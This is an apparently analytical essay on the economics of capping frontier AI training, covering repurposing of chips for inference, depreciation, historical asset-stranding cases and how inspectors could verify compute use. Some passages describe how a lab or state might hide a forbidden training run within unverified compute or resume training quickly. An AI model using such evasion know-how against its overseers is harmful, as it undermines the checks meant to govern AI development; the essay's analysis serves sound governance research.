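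Two other studies of OpenRouter data reach similar conclusions. The blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible* estimates the elasticity at almost exactly one. *State of AI* (2026) finds an overall elasticity below one, although some fast, cheap models became so popular that people used far more tokens in total. All three studies rely on data from the same marketplace, so they are hardly independent.

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) explains why buyers might spend the same amount when tokens get cheaper. Suppose a bank has budgeted $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI, and the price of tokens falls tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts on the same budget, and the lower price is unlikely to make the manager ask for a bigger one. The bank still spends $2 million, so its elasticity of demand is 1.

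Demand could respond more strongly to lower prices over several years. Firms need time to decide where to use AI, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, and cheap tokens let developers build agents that call a model hundreds of times per task. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a 50% price cut and gets an elasticity above one, but that result comes from assumptions about how developers behave rather than from observed purchases.

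A short pause would probably leave total inference revenue flat or somewhat lower, while a longer cap would be more likely to raise it. An elasticity of 2 looks optimistic for the first year.

### Why prices might fall less

The 2.7-fold increase probably overstates a cap's effect, because the imaginary lab starts with only 19% of its compute serving customers, and real labs were already well above that in 2025. If freed compute were divided proportionally among all permitted uses, a 15% cap would roughly double inference for customers at a lab with Anthropic's 2025 split and raise it by 60% at a lab with OpenAI's. If every seller made the same increase, prices would fall to 51% of their old level in the first case and 62% in the second, assuming an elasticity of 1.

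A cap on frontier labs also wouldn't apply to every seller, since Epoch AI estimates that others hold most AI compute. Suppose the capped labs supply half of all inference and raise their output 2.7-fold. Total supply then rises 1.8-fold, and with a demand elasticity of 1, the price falls to 54% of its original level. The capped labs' revenue would rise by 46%, while the uncapped sellers' revenue would fall by 46%.

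In practice, customers don't switch that easily. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* notes that most of the demand for a lab's new model does not come from other labs' customers. Dubach describes cheap and expensive tokens as almost two separate markets. Open-weight models handle 19% of the tokens that large companies use but receive 4% of their spending, while frontier labs get 69% of the money spent on deployment. A cap would cover nearly all the sellers in the expensive market, so prices there could fall almost as far as in the table.

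Growth also limits the damage. At 4.6-fold a year, inference capacity increases 2.7-fold in about eight months and 60% in less than four. A cap would increase supply suddenly, but sellers already expect to handle a larger increase every year. They have managed so far because use has risen too. Dubach reports that customers of Google's own models processed 4.6 times as many tokens through its developer services in the third quarter of 2026 as a year before, which happens to match the growth in capacity.

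The freed chips would also mostly stay with the companies that can earn the most from them. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with the analyst Dylan Patel, covers how the two labs can outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each unit of compute. But part of that advantage comes from having the best models, and a long cap could erode it.

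### The cost of waiting

To put a number on the cost of delay, suppose a $10 billion cluster lasts five years and is worth what it cost. If its value is spread evenly, each year of use is worth $2 billion. (If the cluster is worth less than it cost, a year of delay costs less too.)

Suppose 60% of the cluster was doing work that a new rule forbids. If those chips sit idle for a year, the owner loses 60% of $2 billion, or $1.2 billion. If the owner can instead sell the chips' time to other users at half price, the loss is $0.6 billion. If a regulator takes three months to review a license and the owner sells the time at half price while waiting, the loss is $0.15 billion, or 1.5% of the cluster's price.

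Half price is only an illustration, since discounts on resold capacity and equipment vary widely between industries, but it is close to the 51% calculated above for labs with Anthropic's 2025 split.

Chips probably earn more when they are new, so spreading the value evenly understates the cost of a pause early in their life. If a cluster's earnings fall 30% each year, its first year accounts for $3.6 billion of the $10 billion.

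| What happens to the restricted 60% | Loss if every year is worth the same | Loss if earnings fall by 30% a year and the delay comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Idle for a year | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Sold at half price for a year | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Sold at half price for three months | $0.15 billion | About $0.3 billion |

Either way, finding another use for the chips halves the loss, and a short, predictable review costs far less than a year's pause.

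### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Which column to use depends on how quickly companies should write off their chips, which is still disputed. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that they should write chips off over two or three years, rather than the usual five or six, because Nvidia releases better ones so often. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

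Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, disagreed. He said that month that the company's A100 chips, released in 2020, were all in use, and that it had rented a batch of H100s to a new customer at 95% of the original price when the first contract ended. Companies' accounting estimates also differ. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

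Intrator's examples show that old chips can still attract customers during a shortage, but not what those chips would rent for in a glut, and Intrator has an obvious interest in the answer. Burry's argument understates the value of old chips. They become less competitive when a new generation arrives, but they still work and are cheap to run. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs around 10 cents an hour at $70 per megawatt-hour. The chip typically rents for about $2 an hour, so even if rents fell by three quarters, the owner would do better to keep it running than to switch it off.

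If chips lost value faster, a pause would cost owners of new chips more, since they would lose their chips' most valuable year, but it would cost owners of three-year-old chips less, since those chips would have little value left under any policy. A pause might also slow the loss of value, because labs that may not train frontier models have less reason to buy each new generation, and fewer new chips means less competition for old ones.

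### Revenue from models that don't exist yet

Current customer spending doesn't justify the capacity that companies are building. Investors are paying for it largely because they expect better models to bring in far more money. If restrictions on frontier training prevent those models, data center owners could keep every chip busy and still earn less than they expected.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run, and assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers. At current prices, that 20% would have to bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If a cap raised the share to 51%, it would have to bring in $6.6 trillion to $13.5 trillion. Even if leading labs' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, so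 prices would almost certainly have to fall.

New models also help labs keep their prices up. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model usually stays the same until the lab replaces it with a better model at a similar price. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. But the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Under a long cap, the price of the best permitted model would also fall every year.

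A lower price per token does not always reduce a chip's earnings. If better software lets a chip produce five times as many tokens and the price falls to a fifth, its earnings stay the same. Earnings fall when competition pushes prices down faster than output rises. Competition can be strong for open-weight models, because anyone with suitable chips can offer one. More than 20 providers sell some of these models, and open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability.

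How soon such competition would reach the frontier labs depends on which developers the rule covers. In October Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for other work, a year-long cap on American labs alone would give open-weight developers time to catch up, and the labs' prices could fall toward cost. A treaty that stopped all developers would mostly preserve the gap. Even if open-weight models caught up, the labs' prices might not fall all the way to cost, since open-weight models had less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 despite their lower prices.

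Restraint could also weaken demand for existing models. Labs have been using investors' money to charge some customers less than the service costs. According to The Stack, the rating agency S&P Global warned in July that demand for AI computing could reverse if the labs could no longer raise outside money or stopped subsidizing their customers. Investors might well stop funding those subsidies if they no longer expected more capable models. S&P estimated that OpenAI alone accounted for about half of the $638 billion in future business contracted with Oracle, a cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers.

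The main reply is that people have barely begun to use existing models. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped tomorrow, because more people and firms would adopt AI. They also expect that if the two labs' revenue passed $300 billion a year and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

Much of the demand doesn't require the newest models. Demirer and colleagues found that 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models well below the best available. For many companies, the obstacle is the fixed cost of automation, such as redesigning a process and testing the results. Cheaper tokens do little to reduce that cost. A stable model might help, because companies would not have to repeat the tests every few months.

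Labs could also use the extra compute to improve what they already sell. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 uses about ten times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, according to Dubach. A lab with spare chips could let an existing model reason for longer at the same price. This would often improve the answers without any new training, and might persuade some customers to stay or pay more.

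Revenue over the past few years gives less reason to expect enough paying customers. In You and Bye's account, revenue takes off when a model first becomes useful for something new. OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The 2026 surge came after coding agents became good enough, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If this pattern holds, revenue from existing models would grow for a few years and then level off, and limits on frontier training would prevent the next surge.

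Owners of existing chips may be able to wait a few years for demand to catch up. To sell 2.7 times as much inference at current prices, OpenAI and Anthropic would need about $280 billion in annual revenue instead of $105 billion. At the pace of early 2026, their revenue would grow that much in about six months. At the two-thirds a year implied by Gartner's forecast, it would take almost two years, and longer if that forecast depends on better models. A chip with a five-year life could still earn back a good part of its cost in the time left, provided that the labs stopped adding chips until demand caught up.

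## What happened when other specialized equipment lost its first use?

When the Cold War ended, the US military cut its orders for aircraft and missiles, and many aerospace factories in southern California closed. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) tracks equipment from three of these factories to its next owners. Its data cover more than 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs, which sold for $18.7 million in total.

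For 127 of the more expensive lots, all from one plant, the researchers also knew what the plant had paid and when. They adjusted each purchase price for inflation and for the wear expected at that age, then compared the result with the sale price. On average, the plant received 28 cents per dollar of the adjusted price, so the other 72 cents was a loss beyond ordinary depreciation.

Specialized machines lost the most value. Ramey and Shapiro estimate that if the plant had bought a forklift for $100,000 and resold it at once, it would have received about $59,000. A standard machine tool at the same price would have brought $38,000. A gantry profiler, a machine at least 75 feet long that moves sections of wing or fuselage to the cutter, would have brought $17,000. The forklift and profiler estimates are each based on six or seven lots. Another company's profiler cost $5 million new and sold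 at auction for $2,500.

A wind tunnel from the same industry can produce winds of up to 270 miles per hour. Its new owner rents it for $900 an hour to customers such as architects and bicycle helmet designers. Most of them need only gentle winds, so the top speed brings in no extra revenue. Similarly, the cluster-wide network in a training data center adds little value once the chips are used to serve customers.

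Other aerospace firms bought 24% of the equipment by value, although their industry accounts for less than 1% of American spending on equipment. Makers of metal products and machinery bought 28%, and dealers bought 23%. Aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable machines, and about twice as much for nearly new machine tools.

Finding aerospace buyers took time and money. One plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months negotiating private sales before auctioning the rest. Aerospace firms bought two thirds of the equipment sold privately, by value. Another plant's owner was deep in debt and went straight to auction, where aerospace firms bought less than 5% of the equipment.

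At the plant with the best records, production fell by about three quarters over four years before the owner decided to close it, and winding down took another 13 months. The machines were underused throughout. None of the buildings had sold by the time of the study, and owners of old plants often demolish them because removing asbestos and other hazards would cost more than the buildings are worth. The manufacturers bore most of these losses, and the buyers got the machines cheaply.

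The 28 cents should not be applied directly to AI chips, because it is only what the seller received. Buyers also paid the auction company a fee, usually 10%, and the cost of moving and reinstalling the machines, so the equipment was worth more to them than the seller received. A lab that switches its own chips from research to serving customers avoids all of these costs. On the other hand, the aerospace equipment lost most of its value even though it had many potential users. An auctioneer told the economists that it was about as easy to sell to other industries as equipment gets, scoring it 10 out of 10, compared with 2 for steelmaking equipment.

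Used aircraft sold at a much smaller discount. At the economists' request, the finance researcher Todd Pulvino ran a similar model on 391 aircraft that airlines sold between 1978 and 1991. He found a discount of about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. An airliner can fly for almost any airline, and the industry was growing at the time, but the comparison can't show how much each of these factors helped.

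### When every natural buyer is short of money

*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) explains why equipment in good condition can sell for less than it could earn in its best use when its industry is in trouble. Suppose an airline can't pay its debts and has to sell a plane. Another airline could earn the most with it, but the recession that hurt the seller has probably hurt that airline too, and it can't borrow the money. The plane goes instead to a bank or leasing company, which pays less because it has to find someone to fly it.

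Economists call this a fire sale. In a later survey, *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (2010), Shleifer and Vishny define it as a forced sale in which the buyers who value the asset most are unable to buy, typically because of their own debts.

In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998), Pulvino studied 467 aircraft sales. During slumps, banks and leasing companies bought planes from distressed airlines at 30% below the average market price, about twice the discount that other airlines got. When the industry was growing, there was no discount.

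Franks, Seth and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts* that half of that discount exists because distressed airlines skimp on maintenance, which leaves their planes in worse condition. They found no evidence that the planes ended up with less productive users, and they think people overestimate how much fire sales harm society. Much of the money the seller loses goes to the buyer through the lower price.

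Other frontier labs are the natural buyers of a lab's surplus AI chips, but a cap that binds every lab could leave them all with a surplus. Neoclouds could use the chips, but many are already in debt. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips. If he is right, though, a few rich companies would be the only serious bidders.

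Lenders who seized the chips would be in the same position as the bank with the plane. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* notes that lenders have no good reference for what used chips are worth. McNulty's *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI from June 2025. If xAI defaults, its lenders may take over the Colossus cluster and rent it out. But about 9% of such chips fail each year, and much of the cluster's value depends on whether the engineers who know its quirks still work there. As with the aircraft, poor upkeep could account for much of any discount.

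Some chipmakers have promised to cover lenders' losses. In a leasing deal that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes, Nvidia guarantees that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value during the lease. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, by Stefan Hepp, describes a company that two asset managers set up in June 2026 to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If the payments stop and the chips sell for less than the debt, their manufacturer, Broadcom, covers the difference. Broadcom's business depends on AI chips, so Hepp considers the guarantee weakest in the conditions that would trigger it.

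Still, a cap on training doesn't force anyone to sell. A hyperscaler can keep its chips and run something else on them, and SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 instead of selling it. Fire sales are a risk mainly for owners who can't make their loan payments.

### Graphics cards after Ethereum stopped mining

The closest precedent for a rule on training is the end of mining on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Until September 2022, Ethereum paid people to secure its network by mining, which meant running a demanding calculation. Graphics cards (GPUs) made for video games did this well. Ethereum then switched to a system in which people secure the network by depositing currency. That decision removed one use of the cards for every owner at once, but the cards stayed legal and demand for games was unaffected.

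About 20 million graphics cards were mining Ethereum shortly before it stopped using mining, according to Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022). Other cryptocurrencies could not support nearly that many. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* reports that most cards could earn less than 50 cents a day afterwards.

The table shows average eBay prices for four cards during 2022. The August and September prices come from the same article, and the others come from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023).

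| Card | January | August | September 1–14 | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $2,609 | $957 | $897 | $812 | $871 |
| RTX 3080 | $1,613 | $665 | $609 | $562 | $594 |
| RTX 3070 | $1,086 | $463 | $430 | $376 | $390 |
| RX 5700 XT | $810 | $276 | $218 | $177 | $167 |

Most of the price drop came before the switch. The RTX 3080 lost 62% of its price between January and early September, then only another 2% by November. The older RX 5700 XT lost 73% and then another 23% over the same periods.

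The switch may have lowered GPU prices before it happened, because Ethereum had announced it long in advance and many miners sold early. Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'* describes prices in China plunging over the two months before the switch. But cryptocurrency prices also collapsed in 2022, the chip shortage eased, and newer cards were on the way, so GPU prices alone can't show how much of the fall the switch caused.

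Measuring from January also makes the fall look larger, because prices then included a premium for mining. The RTX 3080 launched in 2020 at $699, and by January miners had helped push its price to $1,613. In November 2022 a used one still sold for 85% of the launch price, so most of the loss was the mining premium, and the card kept its value to gamers. The RX 5700 XT, which miners had especially prized, fell to about 40% of its launch price, though it was also a year older.

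In *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, Harper estimated that the mining cards were worth $7.19 billion, or 30% of the global GPU market. He expected about 16% of the equipment to move to other cryptocurrencies, and miners to sell, scrap or repurpose the rest. He predicted that prices would fall by 25% by the end of the year, or by 15% at best and 50% at worst. By November the RTX 3080 was 11% below its August price, a slightly smaller fall than in his best case.

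Company accounts give some idea of how well the cards did in other computing work. The mining company Hive had 38,000 of them, and it used some to mine other currencies and offered others for rent. CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner Hive Blockchain Touts Privacy of AI Models Running on Its GPUs* (2023) reports that 500 cards brought in $230,000 in one quarter. That is about $5 per card per day, roughly ten times what mining then paid, but those cards were only 1.3% of the fleet. In the year to March 2024, computing services brought in $3.4 million of Hive's $114.5 million revenue, according to Finance Magnates' *Crypto Miner HIVE Sees 8% Revenue Growth, Expands into AI Computing*. A year after another miner, Hut 8, stopped mining with its GPUs, its computing business was earning $4.5 million a quarter, almost the same as before.

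CoreWeave, the best-known success, had earned $9.7 million, or 61% of its revenue, from Ethereum mining, according to The Block. Its total revenue reached $1.92 billion in 2024, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025). CoreWeave got there by borrowing heavily to buy new data center chips, not by finding a better use for its old gaming cards. Its experience running large numbers of GPUs was more useful in the new business than the old cards were.

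Miners found new buyers for their graphics cards within weeks because millions of gamers could each use one. Miners who had bought at the peak bore most of the loss, and gamers got cheaper cards. An AI rack that draws 132 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling has no such market. To reach ordinary customers, its owner would have to sell inference rather than the rack itself.

### Bitcoin mines become AI data centers

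Bitcoin mining chips can do only one calculation, so a mining company that moves into AI has to replace nearly all its machines. It keeps its land and power connection, which have turned out to be worth a great deal.

Core Scientific, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 after Bitcoin's price fell. It emerged in January 2024, and that June it agreed to convert 200 megawatts of its sites to house CoreWeave's AI chips. The 12-year contracts were worth about $3.5 billion. Later additions brought the total to $10.2 billion, according to Blockspace.

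CoreWeave agreed to pay for the conversion up front and to recover about $300 million through lower hosting fees. Core Scientific's share was therefore $1.5 million per megawatt, roughly what it expected to earn from each megawatt in a year. CoreWeave had to cover any costs above that and supply the chips. A GB200 rack costs about $3 million, so enough racks to use one megawatt would cost more than $20 million.

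Core Scientific kept the land, the substations and the grid connections, but had to replace most of the cooling and wiring inside the buildings. It also had to add backup power and faster internet connections, which its Bitcoin mines had not needed because they could shut down for an hour without serious consequences. It planned to move the mining machines to its other sites, since they still had some value for mining but none for other uses. It expected to have the first halls working about a year after signing.

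The investors who lost the most did so in the bankruptcy, before the conversion. Those who still held shares in 2024 gained from the conversion.

A grid connection was valuable because AI companies could not get power fast enough. The rating agency KBRA notes in *AI Compute Financings* that sites with access to scarce power can hold their value much longer than their chips. Feeley expects a failed neocloud's powered site to be its valuable part, with the chips marked down like old inventory.

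That is encouraging for owners of AI sites, but the miners were moving into the country's fastest-growing use of electricity, while owners leaving frontier training would be moving out of it. If restraint also led companies to build fewer data centers, power would become less scarce and the sites would lose some of their value too. Factories and other industries would still want the grid connections, though perhaps not at the same price or in the same places.

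### Fiber after the telecom crash

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid enormous amounts of optical fiber because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. At the same time, engineers learned to send far more traffic through each fiber. By 2002, most long-distance fiber in the United States was dark, meaning it carried no traffic.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million, a price that valued all of its shares at about $400 million. The original shareholders got nothing, and the creditors recovered only a small part of what they were owed. In 2011 another network company, Level 3, agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt.

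According to Chicago Booth, the fiber became indispensable, but many of the financial structures behind its first owners did not survive. The glass and underground routes stayed useful, while operators replaced the electronics at each end as better ones appeared. Traffic took between five and ten years to make good use of much of the fiber, and by then the income often went to people who had not paid to install it.

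*After the AI Crash* proposes a public cloud that would make the state the second owner of the data centers and sustain AI research that companies might stop funding. A government that bought stranded data centers cheaply could use the machines for years, but the low price would not help the first investors.

### Chips can't wait for demand

A fiber cable that lasts 25 years can sit unused for eight and still have 17 years of use left. AI chips have much less time to spare. If, as before, a cluster lasts five years and its earnings fall by 30% each year, standing idle for the first two years takes away 61% of its value, even if demand then recovers fully. Fiber is therefore a reasonable model for a data center's land and grid connection, but a poor one for its chips.

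Owners of durable machines have sometimes been able to keep them through a slump. In an earlier downturn, one of the aerospace plants ran at a very low level for almost a decade without selling its equipment. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been the best choice, since orders might return and the machines would have sold for so little. A lab that expects a cap to end might also wait, but waiting would cost it far more.

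In other respects, owners of AI data centers would be better placed. Demand for military aircraft, Bitcoin and long-distance data capacity fell or disappointed, which reduced the equipment's value in its original use (V0), so much of the owners' loss was not caused by any rule. A cap on training would leave customers free to buy as much inference as before. But if the cap came during a wider collapse in AI spending, owners would lose from both the cap and the fall in demand, and the aerospace prices would become more relevant.

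The size of the shock also matters. Ethereum's switch released cards worth about 30% of the annual GPU market. If sales of AI compute in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will total about 32 million H100-equivalents. A 15% cap would free 4 to 6 million at OpenAI and Anthropic, or 12% to 19% of those sales. That would be a smaller shock than Ethereum's switch, although a cap covering more labs would narrow the gap, and the labs are also among the biggest buyers of new chips. Miners had years of warning, and many used it to sell early. An AI company with similar notice could sign up inference customers, cancel orders for new chips and pay down its debts before a cap took effect.

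## Does the same flexibility make restraint easier to undo?

A company that can cheaply move a cluster from training to inference can usually move it back just as cheaply. DeepSeek, for example, switched some of its servers between serving customers and doing research every night. The flexibility that keeps the cost of restraint low therefore also lets a lab or government abandon it faster.

A cluster keeps more of its value under the rule (V1) if it can resume training the day the rule ends. A regulator who wanted certainty would prefer a cluster that could never train again.

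### Repeating a frontier training run

Labs rarely publish how much computation went into their newest models. David Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations while arguing that a proposed safety cutoff would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His number is round and comes from a political dispute, so the results below are rough.

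For the cluster, take a site in Abilene, Texas, and suppose that it serves only customers. The technology news outlet The Information reported a plan to bring it to 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI treaties, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, which would give Abilene 1.2 million. At the speed assumed earlier, 30% of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each, the time needed is

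10²⁷ / (1,200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400) ≈ 32 days.

With real H100s, which draw about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, it would take 45 days. Blackwell chips do more computation per watt and might take only 24 days.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁷ operations | Days for 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | 138 | 1,380 |
| Abilene at 1.2 gigawatts | 1.2 million | 32 | 320 |
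| Freed by a 15% cap at OpenAI and Anthropic, low estimate | 4 million | 10 | 96 |

The table assumes that all the chips listed in each row can work on one job. The freed chips belong to two companies and are spread across many locations, and Colossus 1 had trouble as a training cluster, so a job on either would take longer in practice than the table shows.

A lab gains little by reproducing a model it already has, so the 10²⁷ column matters more for a company or country that is behind. The 10²⁸ column is a better guide to how long a lab would need to train a much larger model. Even at Abilene, that would take most of a year, which leaves time for someone to notice and respond.

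Better software would shorten the training time. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses the term "software overhang" for the improvements that labs would store up if a rule delayed only training runs, and warns that competitors might steal them. If a year of stored improvements halved the computing needed for a given capability, Abilene would need 160 days instead of 320.

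Returning a cluster to frontier training would also cost the owner income. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 930 million H100-hours regardless of the cluster's size, so if the chips would otherwise rent for $2 an hour, the owner loses about $1.9 billion. If customers have booked the whole cluster, the owner also has to turn them away, and they will complain. Diverting idle chips loses no rent and displaces no customers. Strong demand for inference therefore helps regulators as well as owners, because it makes a secret return to training harder.

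### Serving customers can still improve models

A rule that permits only inference doesn't completely stop models from improving, because a model's answers can become training data, as they do in reinforcement learning. In Larsen and Dean's imaginary lab, about a tenth of customer inference also feeds into training.

Other developers can also use the outputs for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A lab that served more customers would give distillers more answers to train on. But under restraint the lab's best model would be weaker than it would otherwise have been, and the group expects that to slow Chinese developers.

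Models can also do AI research by writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. The chips running those systems would be doing inference, just like chips used to serve customers.

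Most of the proposals therefore depend on what the inference is used for. That is why the AI Futures Project proposes bans on training on customer data and buying AI-generated data, and why labs would log whether an output feeds into training. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap also covers internal inference that supports capabilities R&D, so a lab can't get around the cap by having models do the research.

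Other rules limit which models may help with research. Anthropic has begun to do this on its own, on a small scale. On November 30 it announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

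A waiting period leaves the chips in research, so it costs owners less than a cap but slows research less at first. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

Limiting compute would not stop every improvement. Scher cites research finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 model took less than 10²¹ operations to develop. A single H100 could perform that many in about 39 days. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so researchers still need big experiments to find out which ones matter, and a cap would limit those experiments.

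### What could inspectors establish?

Some companies or governments would probably try to break the rules in secret, so inspectors would need a way to check what flexible hardware is used for. They could start by finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They find that small sites are the hardest to detect. With access to data centers, inspectors could also count chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this possible immediately.

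The Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a treaty between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, slightly more than Colossus 1 holds, and could repeat a 10²⁷ run in about four months. But the group estimates that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with only those chips.

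Inspectors would then have to find out what the known chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the owner declares every job, inspectors check the declarations, and the owner has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

The more compute an owner has, the more complete its accounts must be. Abilene would supply 10.5 billion H100-hours over a year, and a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would take 9% of them. Inspectors who had confirmed how 95% of the hours were used could therefore rule out a complete run at that site. For a lab with 6 million H100-equivalents, the same run would take less than 2% of a year's computing, so it could fit within the unconfirmed 5%.

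Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version of their disclosure scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's compute, a lab under a 15% cap could actually use 21%. That would still be a large cut from 64%. But the error would be far too large for a treaty meant to prevent even one large training run, because 6% of the larger lab's compute could complete three runs of 10²⁷ operations in a year.

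Frequent checks would help. Abilene would finish less than half of a 10²⁷ run between two of Larsen and Dean's fortnightly reports. Auditors could also work at the lab full time. Scher points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Some of these methods already exist, and others need years of work.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
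|---|---|---|
| Sales records, visits and cameras | How many chips there are, and where | Usable now, with access |
| Workload logs and resident auditors | How a company says it uses its chips, and whether its records agree | Usable now, but labs and auditors need to test the details |
| Whistleblower rewards and interviews | Whether insiders know of violations | Usable now |
| Devices that record network traffic | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The basic equipment is on sale, but nobody has demonstrated a complete system |
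| Rerunning a sample of declared jobs | Whether a job was what the owner declared | Between rival countries, needs a data center both trust |
| Chips that run only approved models | Whether a forbidden model is in use | Needs substantial research |

Estimates differ on how long it would take to develop the missing parts of a verification system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI data centers within a few years. One such scheme would require purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that all sides had checked. Astral Codex Ten estimates that monitoring technology would take one to two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports wider disagreement among experts about mechanisms built into the hardware. Optimists expect production at scale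 within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

The delay matters to owners because data centers might have to shut down under a treaty that countries couldn't verify. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably force such a shutdown. For now, the case for cheap repurposing is therefore much stronger under a domestic rule, which a government can enforce with auditors and penalties, than under a treaty between rivals.

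Monitoring a data center looks much cheaper than shutting it down. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, estimates that devices recording the traffic in and out of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, and that recording samples of the traffic between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5%. For the $10 billion cluster with a five-year life, sampling would cost at most $150 million, whereas a year's shutdown would cost at least $2 billion.

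The kind of monitoring also determines what owners may do. Checking that chips only run permitted models is probably easier than checking that training stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on the first check, because the second would let some training continue. This matters to owners too, because a blanket ban would stop them from training smaller models for customers.

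### Three ways to handle the dilemma

A government could leave the hardware flexible and monitor it, make it less suited to training, or limit how much of it exists. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on connection speed, and two include caps on chip production.

Hardware is worth more to its owner if it can return to training when a restriction ends. In the earlier example, selling 60% of a $10 billion cluster's time at half price cost its owner $0.6 billion a year. If the rule ends after one year and the cluster returns to training, the owner loses only that $0.6 billion. If engineers have made the cluster permanently unfit for training, the loss continues for all five years and reaches $3 billion, assuming that the discount lasts. The ability to return to training is then worth $2.4 billion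 to the owner. If the rule outlasts the chips, that ability is worth nothing, because the owner would never get to use it.

Monitoring warns other parties of a violation but doesn't slow the violator down. Abilene could still finish a 10²⁷ run in about a month, so the other parties would have to decide what to do within weeks.

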